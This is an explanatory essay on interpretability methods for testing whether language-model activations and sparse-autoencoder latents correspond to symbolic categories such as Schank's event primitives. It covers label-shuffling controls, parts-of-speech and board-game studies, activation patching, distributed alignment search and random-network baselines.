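Representational similarity analysis tests for correspondence without matching individual units. The researcher measures how similar the activations are for every pair of sentences and checks whether pairs that share a primitive are more similar than pairs that don't. A high score shows that the overall layout of the activations agrees with the inventory, but it doesn't show whether any individual unit matches a primitive. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) demonstrates a related problem with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity score. The paper fitted a map from one set of language-model activations to another and then rotated the map at random. The rotated map predicted the target activations less accurately than their average would have,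 but CKA did not change because its formula does not include the map.

### The best of 131,072 latents

With enough latents, some will match any category by luck. Suppose a researcher has only 20 sentences, ten of them ATRANS, and each of 131,072 latents is active on a random ten of the 20. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten sentences out of 20, so the chance that at least one latent matches ATRANS perfectly is 51 per cent.

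To correct for this, the researcher shuffles the labels, searches the whole dictionary again and records the best score. The researcher repeats this many times and compares the real best score with the distribution of shuffled best scores. Rescoring only the winning latent on shuffled labels would set the baseline much too low. In the example with 1,000 sentences, that latent would average an F1 of about 0.08, whereas the best of 131,072 random latents could reach about 0.25.

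An F1 of 0.60 is well above both figures, but shuffling individual sentences is still the wrong control if latents respond to verbs. Suppose the 1,000 sentences contain 50 verbs, with 20 sentences each, and five of the verbs describe transfer. The researcher should then shuffle which five verbs count as ATRANS. A latent that is active on exactly one of the five scores 0.33, and a latent that is active on exactly two scores 0.57. There are only 1,225 pairs of verbs, and any set of five contains ten of them, so a large dictionary could well contain a latent for one of those ten. The real latent's 0.60 would then be barely higher than the best score for five arbitrary verbs.

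Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this kind of control when they searched about 32,000 latents for those that distinguish a model's answers to introspective questions from its answers to practical ones. They randomly split the answers into two groups 200 times, each time recording the largest difference for any latent. For Schank's eleven primitives, 200 splits would be slightly too few, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/201, which is above the 5 per cent threshold divided by eleven (1/220).

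Klotz and colleagues use an SAE with random weights as a baseline and subtract its score, because larger dictionaries get better matches even without training. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) replaces the trained concept detectors with random ones and finds that these match an image model's latents least well. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) pairs each latent with an artificial double and counts the latent as a discovery only if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its double does. This limits the expected share of false discoveries when many latents are selected at once.

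### Parts of speech in Llama 3

The closest completed test of a hand-designed inventory concerns parts of speech. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) looked for 17 categories, such as noun and verb, in Llama 3 8B. It used an English corpus of about 14,000 sentences and 252,000 tokens, with every word already labeled.

The researchers ran the sentences through the model, took the activations at layer 30, close to the output, and encoded them with an existing SAE of 131,072 latents. For each part of speech, they trained a linear probe on the latents to separate it from the other sixteen, with a penalty that set most weights to zero. They ranked the latents with positive weights and took them from the top until the group reached 95 per cent coverage. For a category *c* and the *k* highest-ranked latents:

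coverage<sub>c</sub>(k) = tokens of category c with at least one of the k latents active / all tokens of category c

The SAE was trained without these labels, but Bondielli and colleagues used them to choose the latents in each group. They therefore checked the groups on text they had not used for the selection. The last column below shows the average number of the 17 groups active on a token of each category, calculated from their results.

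| Part of speech | Latents in its group | Coverage on new text | Groups active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating conjunction ("and") | 4 | 98% | 3.7 |
| Determiner ("the") | 11 | 98% | 2.8 |
| Noun | 34 | 95% | 2.8 |
| Interjection ("well") | 38 | 92% | 9.9 |
| Verb | 52 | 95% | 3.1 |
| Adjective | 81 | 94% | 3.1 |

No category reached the threshold with one latent. Together, the 17 groups contain 498 latents, 12 per cent of which belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these 498 was about as accurate as one that used the whole dictionary. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that parts of speech correspond to groups of latents rather than single ones. The group sizes alone don't fully establish this, because a latent that was active on 94 per cent of determiners and nothing else would be an excellent match but still miss the threshold. The sizes also depend on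 the layer, as nouns needed 12 latents at layer 2 and 38 at layer 15.

The groups cover their categories well but are not specific to them. An average verb activates its own group and about two others. Bondielli and colleagues measure this as distinctiveness, a group's coverage of its own category divided by the summed coverage of all 17 groups on that category's tokens. The average was 0.27, where 1 is the maximum and 0.06 is chance. They interpret a score of 1 to mean that a group is active only on its own category. But a group could score 1 and still be active on other parts of speech, because the formula measures how many other groups are active on that category's tokens.

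A test on short artificial sentences, such as "I see the dog", measured false alarms directly. Recall was 0.94 but precision was only 0.19 (F1 0.32), so about four in five of the labels the groups assigned were wrong. Some errors came from latents that respond to the first token of any text. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence, these latents activated on the "1" instead of the "I".

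To test whether the probe was memorising words, Bondielli and colleagues followed Hewitt and Liang in giving each word a random part of speech and training the probe again. It reached 54 per cent accuracy, against 88 per cent with the real labels. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role. But a probe on the model's input embeddings, which contain no information about context, also reached 88 per cent, and one on the raw activations at layer 30 reached 92, so most of the accuracy can be achieved before the model has processed the sentence.

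The group sizes fit this explanation. English has few coordinating conjunctions, so four latents could cover them with one latent per word and no general category. Bondielli and colleagues interpret the order of the sizes mainly as reflecting how many word forms each category has.

In another control, they replaced the 498 latents with random ones, and accuracy fell to 24 per cent. This shows that the selected latents carry relevant information, but the random ones may have been active too rarely to be useful. A stricter control would repeat the whole procedure with the shuffled labels and count how many latents an arbitrary set of verbs needs for 95 per cent coverage. If random sets needed no more latents than the transfer verbs, a compact group for ATRANS would be little evidence that the primitive has a learned counterpart.

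*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) tests the opposite direction, using a token's part of speech to predict whether a latent is active. For many of the most frequently active latents in early layers, the AUC was about 0.8. Nouns were good predictors and verbs less so, which is a discouraging sign for event primitives, since most of them distinguish kinds of verbs.

### Board games, where the true state is known

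If an SAE has no latent for a category, either the network lacks the category or the SAE has missed it. Researchers can distinguish these explanations in board games because they can calculate the true state of the board after every move. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two small language models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone.

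Their inventory consists of facts such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues scored the SAEs in two ways. What they call coverage is not the same as coverage by a group. It takes the best F1 of any single latent for each fact and averages over the facts:

coverage = average over facts g of max<sub>latents i</sub> F1(i, g)

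The board reconstruction metric labels each latent with every fact that the latent predicts with at least 95 per cent precision in 1,000 games. In 1,000 other games, it predicts a fact whenever any latent with that label is active, and the score is the F1 of the resulting board.

| Game and measure | SAE on an untrained network | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
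| Chess: reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello: coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello: reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The probes show that the trained networks contain nearly all the facts, but the best single latent for each fact has an average F1 of only about 0.5. Groups of latents do much better because many latents are precise but incomplete. Each reveals part of the board in some positions, and together they reveal nearly all of it. A search for a single ATRANS latent could likewise fail if the information is spread across several latents.

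The Othello coverage may look worse than it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used the same scoring program on a similar model. They found that the program averages over 192 facts but leaves out empty squares, so only 128 facts can score and the maximum is 0.667. If the same ceiling applied in 2024, 0.52 would be 78 per cent of the maximum. In that case, the gap between the probe and the SAE would be smaller than the table suggests, because the probe scored 0.99 and so cannot have had this ceiling.

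The choice of inventory mattered even in chess, which has few rules. Karvonen and colleagues found that the latents usually represent pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as white or black. They therefore used only activations from just before White's move, where the two descriptions coincide. If they had used every move and looked for "white knight on f3", many good latents would have seemed to match only half the time. Similarly, a network could represent transfers as gains and losses for whoever the story is about, in which case its latents would match ATRANS poorly.

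Later work suggests that much of the mismatch comes from the SAE. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained a probe that read the contents of each square with 99.4 per cent accuracy. After the researchers removed the directions that the probe used, a new probe did no better than chance. The network therefore has one linear code for the board, with no second copy that a linear probe can find. Yet when Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE with roughly the same number of active latents, reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. A researcher using the wrong SAE could easily have concluded that the network represented the board only in part. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to keep general latents intact, scored about the same as other designs on these measures and somewhat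 worse when many latents were active.

### Rebuilding activations from symbolic features

A researcher can also reverse the direction of the test and predict the activations from the symbols. Zhang and McCoy did this when they rebuilt sentence representations from fillers and roles. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, call the general method an encoding probe. They describe each token with several sets of features, fit a linear regression from all of these to the activation, and measure the share of the variance that remains unexplained on new data:

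unexplained variance = 1 − R²

Then they leave out one set and refit the regression. The increase in unexplained variance is what that set contributes beyond the others.

The results can differ sharply from those of ordinary probes. In the speech model wav2vec2, leaving out the features for speech sounds made the reconstruction worse than leaving out the speaker did, so the sounds account for more of the activations. Yet a probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3 per cent.

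Shen and colleagues also compared words with syntax in BERT. They represented words with static vectors, which are the same in every context, and syntax with features that included parts of speech and a word's position in the sentence's grammatical tree. Words contributed more, but syntax still added something when the word vectors were present. Its contribution could include information about the words themselves that is missing from the vectors. The researchers note that the size of a contribution also depends on how many features a set contains and how detailed they are.

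For event primitives, one would predict the activation from the verb and the primitive, then leave out the primitive to measure its contribution. If each verb has its own yes-or-no feature and always belongs to the same primitive, that contribution would be practically zero on familiar verbs, because the verb feature already determines the primitive. This would happen even in a network with a strong direction shared by transfer verbs. The test works on new verbs, because the regression has no weights for them and only the primitive can improve the prediction. Even then, a small contribution would not show that the category is unimportant to the network.

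### Latents trained to match

If unsupervised latents match an inventory poorly, a researcher can train them to match it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, did this for relations such as a person's birth city or university. They first trained an SAE on GPT-2 in the usual way. Then they reserved one latent, or slot, for each of six relations, left 10,000 others free, and continued training with labelled questions. An added loss term penalises the SAE unless the slot for the correct relation is the most active:

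L<sub>align</sub> = cross-entropy(softmax(slot values), correct relation)

Other terms discourage the free latents from carrying the same information and train the slots to predict the answer. The method works well for controlling the model. Yang and colleagues made the model answer about a different relation in 94.8 per cent of cases by switching from one slot to another.

The training objective directly rewards a match between slots and relations, so finding one is not a discovery. If a researcher reserved a slot for ATRANS and supplied enough labelled sentences, the slot would become active on transfers as long as the category was decodable. This would be no stronger evidence that the network groups events as Schank did than a successful probe would be. Yang and colleagues likewise describe their slots as a product of supervised training and not necessarily the model's native structure.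 Their ordinary SAE is more informative on this question. It scored exactly zero for all six relations on a measure of whether one latent stands out from the rest.

Labels can also influence the match through the choice of SAE, even if no SAE is trained on them. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess model Maia-2, trained SAEs without labels, then chose among them partly by how well their best latents matched 93 labelled chess concepts. It used separate concepts for its main analysis. A search for event primitives would need the same separation. If researchers tried fifty SAEs and kept the one with the best ATRANS latent, its ATRANS score would be inflated, and the shuffled-label control would have to include all fifty.

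## Testing whether the network uses the category

A latent can match ATRANS closely and still have no effect on what the network does. To test whether the network uses the latent, researchers change part of an activation while the network runs and look at what happens to the output.

### Ablation and patching

The simplest such intervention is ablation, which removes a component. Suppose a network reads "Ann gave Bo the key. Does Ann still have it?" and correctly answers "no". A researcher sets a latent for transfers to zero, lets the later layers run as usual and checks the answer again. Griffiths and Musolesi tested their role neurons this way.

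Ablation can mislead whether the network then answers wrongly or correctly. The component may never be zero in normal use, so a wrong answer could mean only that the later layers received an activation unlike any from training. A correct answer doesn't prove that the network wasn't using the component, because other parts of a language model can compensate for its loss. If the network needs a representation of ATRANS, removing it should do some damage, but Schank's theory doesn't predict which wrong answer should appear.

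Activation patching allows a more exact prediction, because it replaces the component with its value from another sentence:

1. Run the network on a source sentence, "Ann told Bo the code", and save the component's value.
2. Run the network on the base sentence, "Ann gave Bo the key", up to the same layer.
3. Replace the component's value with the saved one.
4. Let the later layers run, and read the answer.

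This is also called an interchange intervention, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as fixing a variable at the value it would take for a different input. The new value comes from a real sentence, so the network does produce it. Zhang and McCoy approximated such interventions with patches built from tensor products.

### Causal abstraction

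To predict the result of a swap, the researcher needs a symbolic model of the task. A simple one for Ann and Bo has four variables: the type of event, the actor, the recipient and the object. After an ATRANS, only the recipient has the object, while after an MTRANS the actor still has it too.

In the symbolic model, replacing the type in "Ann gave Bo the key" with the type from "Ann told Bo the code" has these effects:

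| Question | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Does Ann still have it? | No | Yes |
| Does Bo have it now? | Yes | Yes |
| What did Bo get? | The key | The key |

The network should give the same answers when the researcher swaps the component that supposedly represents the type. If the network's last answer changed to "the code", the component would contain information about the object as well as the type. The researcher can't use this pair of sentences to tell whether the component also contains information about the people, because Ann and Bo appear in both. That test would need a source sentence with other names, such as "Tom told Di the code".

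A symbolic model is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the model has a counterpart in the network, and swapping the counterpart always has the same effect as swapping the variable. This requires much more than giving the same answers to ordinary questions, which a network with a separate rule for every verb could also do.

Geiger and colleagues relate such tests to three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. A successful swap provides evidence for all three, because the network treats a gift as a piece of news and gives the wrong answer expected from that mistake.

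### Interchange accuracy

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of base and source sentences and count how often the network and the symbolic model agree:

interchange accuracy = (number of pairs for which the network's answer after the swap equals the symbolic model's answer after the swap) / (number of pairs)

The score depends on the choice of pairs. If the base and source have the same type in half of the pairs, the answer to "Does Ann still have it?" should stay the same in that half, so a swap that did nothing would score 50 per cent in a network that answers correctly. If 90 per cent of the pairs had the same type, it would score 90 per cent. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where the answer should change.

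### How distributed alignment search finds the counterpart

The symbolic model does not specify where in the network its variables might be. In a network built by hand, each variable could have its own units. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the network receives four items and must decide whether the first two and the last two both match or both differ. One pair of units computes max(0, x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) and max(0, x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>), which are equal only if the first two items match. Replacing the values of both units with their values from another input does the same to the variable "the first two are the same".

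Variables rarely match units this neatly in trained networks. In earlier work on the same task, Geiger and other colleagues could not find units in a trained network that matched the variables. They found a match after rotating the activation space, so that each variable corresponded to certain directions instead of certain units.

Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation from examples. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes it, the search learns a matrix R whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of length 1 in activation space. The swap replaces the base activation's position along those directions with the source activation's position and leaves everything else alone:

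h<sub>new</sub> = h<sub>base</sub> + RR<sup>T</sup>(h<sub>source</sub> − h<sub>base</sub>)

A toy network with two units shows why the directions matter. Suppose the event type lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), where a value of 5 means ATRANS and −5 means MTRANS. The object lies along (0.8, −0.6), where a value of 5 means the key and 10 means the code.

| | Activation | Type | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
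| Base: Ann gave Bo the key | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Source: Ann told Bo the code | (5, −10) | −5 | 10 |
| Base with the first unit swapped | (5, 1) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Base with the second unit swapped | (7, −10) | −3.8 | 11.6 |
| Base with the type direction swapped | (1, −7) | −5 | 5 |

Swapping either unit changes both the type and the object. Only swapping along the type direction changes the ATRANS to an MTRANS without changing the key.

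In a real network, the search starts with arbitrary directions. For each pair of sentences, it performs the swap and compares the network's output with the answer that the symbolic model predicts. It then adjusts R to make that answer more probable, while the network's own weights stay the same. The loss is:

loss = −Σ log p(symbolic model's answer | base sentence, swapped component)

The researcher afterwards measures interchange accuracy on pairs that the search did not use.

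The symbolic model supplies the training answers, so the search, like a probe, can only test a category the researcher already has in mind. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because it covers only one layer and a few words at a time. By a middle layer, the activations for "Bo" and "key" may already contain information from "gave", in which case changing the activation at the verb would leave information about the old event type at those other words.

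### Circuits for semantic roles

The Ann and Bo test would show whether a network uses the difference between ATRANS and MTRANS. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) used interventions to study the related question of how models represent participants' roles. They gave language models pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The courier delivered the package to the" and "The courier delivered the package with the". The expected next words were "office", a goal, and "truck", an instrument. The study covered eight roles and kept only the pairs that a model completed as expected.

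To find which parts of the model were responsible for the difference, the researchers treated each attention head and each layer's MLP, which processes each word's activation separately, as a node. For each connection between nodes, they estimated how the loss would change if the signal from one sentence replaced the signal from the other. The estimate multiplies the difference between the two signals by the sensitivity of the loss to the receiving node's input, averaged over five steps between the sentences. This is much faster than patching every connection. The 200 connections with the highest scores made up the circuit for a role.

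The abstract reports that 89 to 92 per cent of the attribution lies within 28 nodes, and the detailed results for Pythia 1B reach that level with 20. But these percentages are shares of the attribution inside the circuit, calculated after the researchers discarded all but the top 200 connections. The circuits for the main roles contained only 31 to 36 nodes. If the attribution had been spread evenly over 36 nodes, 20 of them would have held 56 per cent. Attribution is therefore concentrated within the circuits, but the figures don't show that 28 nodes account for nine-tenths of the model's processing of roles.

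The nodes are also large. In the diagrams of the final circuits, each role has 18 to 22 nodes, of which two to seven are attention heads. The model has only 16 MLPs, so the other 14 to 16 nodes seem to include most layers' MLPs for every role. Such a circuit narrows the search for a role much less than a group of 20 latents would.

Aljaafari and colleagues then compared the 30 most important nodes in different models. Overlap here means the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

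| Models compared | Overlap of nodes | Overlap of connections |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M and Pythia 410M | 24% | 11% |
| Pythia 14M and Pythia 1B | 29% | 12% |
| Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B | 42% | 17% |
| Pythia 1B and Llama 1B | 51% | 14% |

The overlap across different sizes of Pythia is 24 to 42 per cent. The often-quoted upper figure of 51 per cent comes from comparing models of about the same size from two families.

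Some of this overlap may have little to do with roles. Pythia 1B and Llama 1B both have 16 layers, and two sets of 30 nodes that shared only the 16 MLPs would overlap by 36 per cent. Attention heads are harder to compare. Their order within a layer is arbitrary in separately trained models, so a match between head 2 in one model and head 2 in another could be a coincidence.

The more direct causal evidence comes from running Pythia 1B with only the circuit's connections active. The circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with none of the connections. It scored about 0.64 for instruments and 0.78 for locations. With reworded prompts, for example "near the" instead of "in the", the scores were 0.66 and 0.73. So the connections matter for choosing the next word after more than one preposition.

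It is less certain whether they represent roles. A model could learn that "with the" and "using the" often precede tools, and that "in the" and "near the" often precede places, without representing what part each thing plays in the event. A harder test would use a preposition that can mark two roles, such as "with", which can introduce a companion or an instrument. The eight roles also do not include the agent, so the experiment cannot show how a model represents who gave the package and who received it.

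### Changing a probe's verdict

An intervention also might not reach the network's output. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) studied relations between words, such as antonymy ("happy" and "sad") and hypernymy (from "dog" to the more general "animal"). They trained linear probes on the latents of existing sparse autoencoders for three language models and picked the latents with the largest weights for each relation, up to 296 out of 32,768.

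They then performed two interventions. In one, they inserted a relation's latents into examples with unrelated words and measured how many more of these the probe assigned to that relation. In the other, they set the latents to zero in examples of the relation and measured how often the probe changed its correct answer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Relation | Switched to the relation after insertion | Lost after removal |
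|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% |
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% |
| Hyponymy ("dog" to "beagle") | 75% | 41% |

The effects were much weaker in GPT-2 and Pythia 70M, where insertion switched at most 25 per cent of examples. Randomly chosen latents had less than a tenth of the effect of the selected ones.

Diera and Scherp state that they measured the effects on the probe, not on the model's output. This matters because the result follows partly from how they chose the latents. Changing the latents with the largest weights will usually change a linear probe's score a lot, and changing random latents, which mostly have small weights, will change it less. Both would be true even if the language model never used any of these latents.

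Removing up to about 256 latents left the probe's classification unchanged in 65 per cent of hypernymy cases, which suggests that other latents carry some of the same information. For an event primitive, however, the equivalent experiment could make a probe classify "Ann gave Bo the key" as MTRANS while the network still answered that Ann no longer has the key.

### Why an unrestricted map can align anything

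Interchange interventions do test the output, but they have a different weakness. The rotation in distributed alignment search is one kind of alignment map, a reversible function that turns activations into a form in which the symbolic variables can be swapped. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated.

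"The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be aligned with any algorithm that solves it if there is no limit on how complex the map between them can be. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activation in each layer can produce each possible output, and that the network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps.

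The proof relies on the fact that an activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. It can arrange the activations for "Ann gave Bo the key" and "Ann told Bo the code" so that swapping a component produces whichever activation makes the network answer "yes". The map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, and the swap succeeds even if "gave" and "sold" have nothing in common inside the network.

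The experiments show that such maps can be learned in practice. One task used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100 per cent in untrained Pythia models with random weights. The algorithm also matched the two smallest trained models, although they couldn't do the task.

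The sentence about the mango describes an ATRANS, but the algorithm tracks only the order of the names, so even a genuine match would provide no evidence about possession.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and Minder's team found that linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and that their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did. A linear map is less able to perform the task by itself, so its success is better evidence about the network.

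This reply assumes that the network represents the relevant variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear way, though in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable this way. If ATRANS were such a variable, a linear search would miss it. Sutter and Minder's team call this a dilemma, because researchers may overlook what is there if they use linear maps but can find anything if the maps are unrestricted. They recommend linear maps only where there is reason to expect linear representations.

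Even a linear map can produce a false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, demonstrate this with a rule that English doesn't have, under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Imagine a network with a unit *g* for gender that affects nothing, and a direction *n* that controls the verb, which is singular if *n* is negative and plural if it is positive. An alignment map can use these two variables:

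z = g

w = n − 2g

To return to the original values, the map sets g = z and n = w + 2z. For "the man", *g* and *n* are both −1, so *w* is 1. For "the woman", *g* is 1 and *n* is −1. Swapping *z* from "the woman" into "the man" has this result:

| | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1 | −1 | is |
| The woman | 1 | −1 | is |
| The man, with z from "the woman" | 1 | 3 | are |

The swap makes gender control the verb, although gender does not affect the verb in the network itself. The map links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a separate direction that controls the output. In this example, a rotation could raise *n* only to 0, the border between singular and plural. If *g* differed more between men and women, a rotation would also be enough.

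The researchers found such a false match in Pythia 1B by adding a linear transformation of just two dimensions to a rotation. They found another in Llama 3.1 8B for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Swapping the component changed the sum as if the model had or hadn't carried. But removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly seems to depend on them. This is strong evidence against the match but not proof, because the model may have compensated for the removal.

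For events, the equivalent would be a map that combines an unused direction separating "gave" from "told" with a direction that pushes the network towards answering "yes". This map would pass the original test on Ann and Bo, so ablation is still useful after a successful swap. If the network still answers questions about possession correctly without the component, it probably doesn't depend on that component.

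### New verbs and new inferences

The other reply to the objection is to require the match to hold for new cases. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and a map that works as a lookup table has no entry for an unfamiliar input. In the mango task, interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names not used in the search. For event types, the researcher could use "give", "hand", "tell" and "inform" to find the component, then test it with "bequeath" and "confide".

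Success on new verbs would rule out a table of familiar ones, but the component might still contain the verb's whole identity. In that case, swapping the component would make the network treat "bequeathed" as "confided", and the network could then apply a rule specific to "confided". A sentence with "mail" can test for this. After an MTRANS replaces the ATRANS in "Ann mailed Bo the key", the answer to "Does Ann still have it?" should become "yes", while the answer to "Did it go by post?" should remain "yes". If the second answer changes, the swap has replaced more than the change of possession.

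The researcher can also test the swap on new questions that were not used to train the map. The answer to "Is Ann now without it?" should change from "yes" to "no", so a component that merely pushes the network towards "yes" would fail. The answer to "How many people have it now?" should change from one to two, which is an even harder test. If the network uses ATRANS and MTRANS as Schank intended, one swap should change all of these answers.

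## How symbolic structure gets read into a network

Most interpretations of a latent begin with someone looking at the texts that activate it and giving it a name, which is quicker than swapping components. A name like ATRANS suggests an actor, a recipient and the inference that the giver no longer has the object, whether or not the latent has anything to do with them.

### Wishful names

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised a similar habit among programmers in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). In a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes, McDermott imagines a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. The name assumes what the researcher has yet to prove, and the researcher is the person most likely to be fooled. McDermott advises calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding.

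Schank's ATRANS would do fairly well on this test. If someone renamed it G0035, the program would still infer, from its rules, that the object had left the giver and reached the recipient. A latent called ATRANS has no such rules, so removing its name leaves only a direction in activation space and a collection of texts.

Language models now usually write these names, because an SAE can have too many latents for people to describe. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren, et al., 2025) describes the standard procedure. One model, the explainer, reads five to twenty of the texts that activate a latent most strongly and describes what they have in common. Another, the evaluator, uses the description to predict which texts in a test set activate the latent.

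A label can score well on this test and still be much too general. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested each label on 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random texts that don't. Suppose a latent is active only on "give". The label "the verb give" classifies all 100 texts correctly. The label "transfers of possession" classifies 99 correctly if one of the random texts mentions a sale. Distinguishing the two labels requires many texts about selling, lending and stealing, but a random sample contains few of them.

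Labels can also suggest the wrong primitive. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) discusses latent 3,663 in an SAE for a small one-layer model. Its automatic label mentions physical actions involving force or effort, which sounds like Schank's PROPEL. But the texts that activate the latent most strongly include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", which Schank would have classed as MOVE.

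*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early test of automatic labels, examined labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that fitted its label, and whether intervening on the neuron had the effect that the label implied. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal effect. SAE latents are usually easier to describe than neurons, and in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, labels for a fully trained SAE were 90 per cent accurate on average. However, that test measured only whether the labels matched the texts that activated the latents, and did not include interventions.

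Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, focus on the second. They used the model's weights to calculate which tokens each latent makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the latents promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". They also switched off a sample of such latents in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In at least 88 per cent of pairs, this changed the top token's score more than switching off a comparable latent did. The figure of a quarter depends on the thresholds they chose, and one criterion was similar spelling, which a latent for ATRANS that promoted "sold", "lent" and "gave" might not meet.

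Boggust and colleagues make labels more exact by writing them in a small formal language that distinguishes between an exact string, a word in all its forms, and a field of related meanings. A latent for "give" and a latent for transfers would then have clearly different labels. These labels were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions but shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. McDermott's simpler remedy is to call latent 3,663 by its number until someone has tested what it does.

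### Structure that was already in the text

An accurate label may describe the text rather than anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and tested the labels. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage.

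A further control helps to explain this. When the researchers gave a word a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance. In an ordinary untrained network, "give" has an arbitrary vector, but it is the same vector each time. Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why random layers need not destroy this regularity. Suppose the input *x* is a sum of a few directions from a large set *D*, and the list *z* records which of them are present:

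x = Dz

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by a random matrix *W* changes the directions but not the list. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "give" in an untrained network, and a language model can label that latent correctly.

Latents from trained and random models differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent that is active on one token scores 0 bits, and one that is equally active on four scores 2 bits. In trained models the scores rose in later layers, while in random models they stayed low. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a rough measure of abstraction. "Give", "gives", "gave" and "given" are different tokens, so a latent for one verb could score as high as a latent for "give", "sell", "lend" and "steal".

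SAEs can still find more in a trained network than in an untrained one. In the chess experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, SAEs on untrained networks did far worse. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess and text give different results because the data differ. A rare word such as "serendipitous" identifies its own concept, but no particular move identifies a knight fork. "Give" similarly identifies a transfer, so a latent for transfer is little evidence of learning. A latent for Mary's having the book after three transfers would be stronger evidence, because no single word supplies that fact.

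*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same control to probes. One experiment used probes to detect whether a film review was positive, both in BERT and in 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but their advantage over probes on the random copies was not statistically significant at any layer. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

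Another experiment kept the trained word vectors of Pythia 160M, randomised only the layers above them, and tested how well the latitude and longitude of places could be predicted from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation, and the output of the random layers still explained about 38 per cent. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but they added much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

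This second design suits event primitives well because trained word vectors may already put "give" near "sell", and a probe could use that similarity to classify new verbs even if the later layers didn't use it. Hewitt and Liang's random labels test how much a probe can memorise, while random layers test how much of its score it could reach without trained later layers.

### Picking the best of many thousands

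The paper on dead salmons takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional content. It had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

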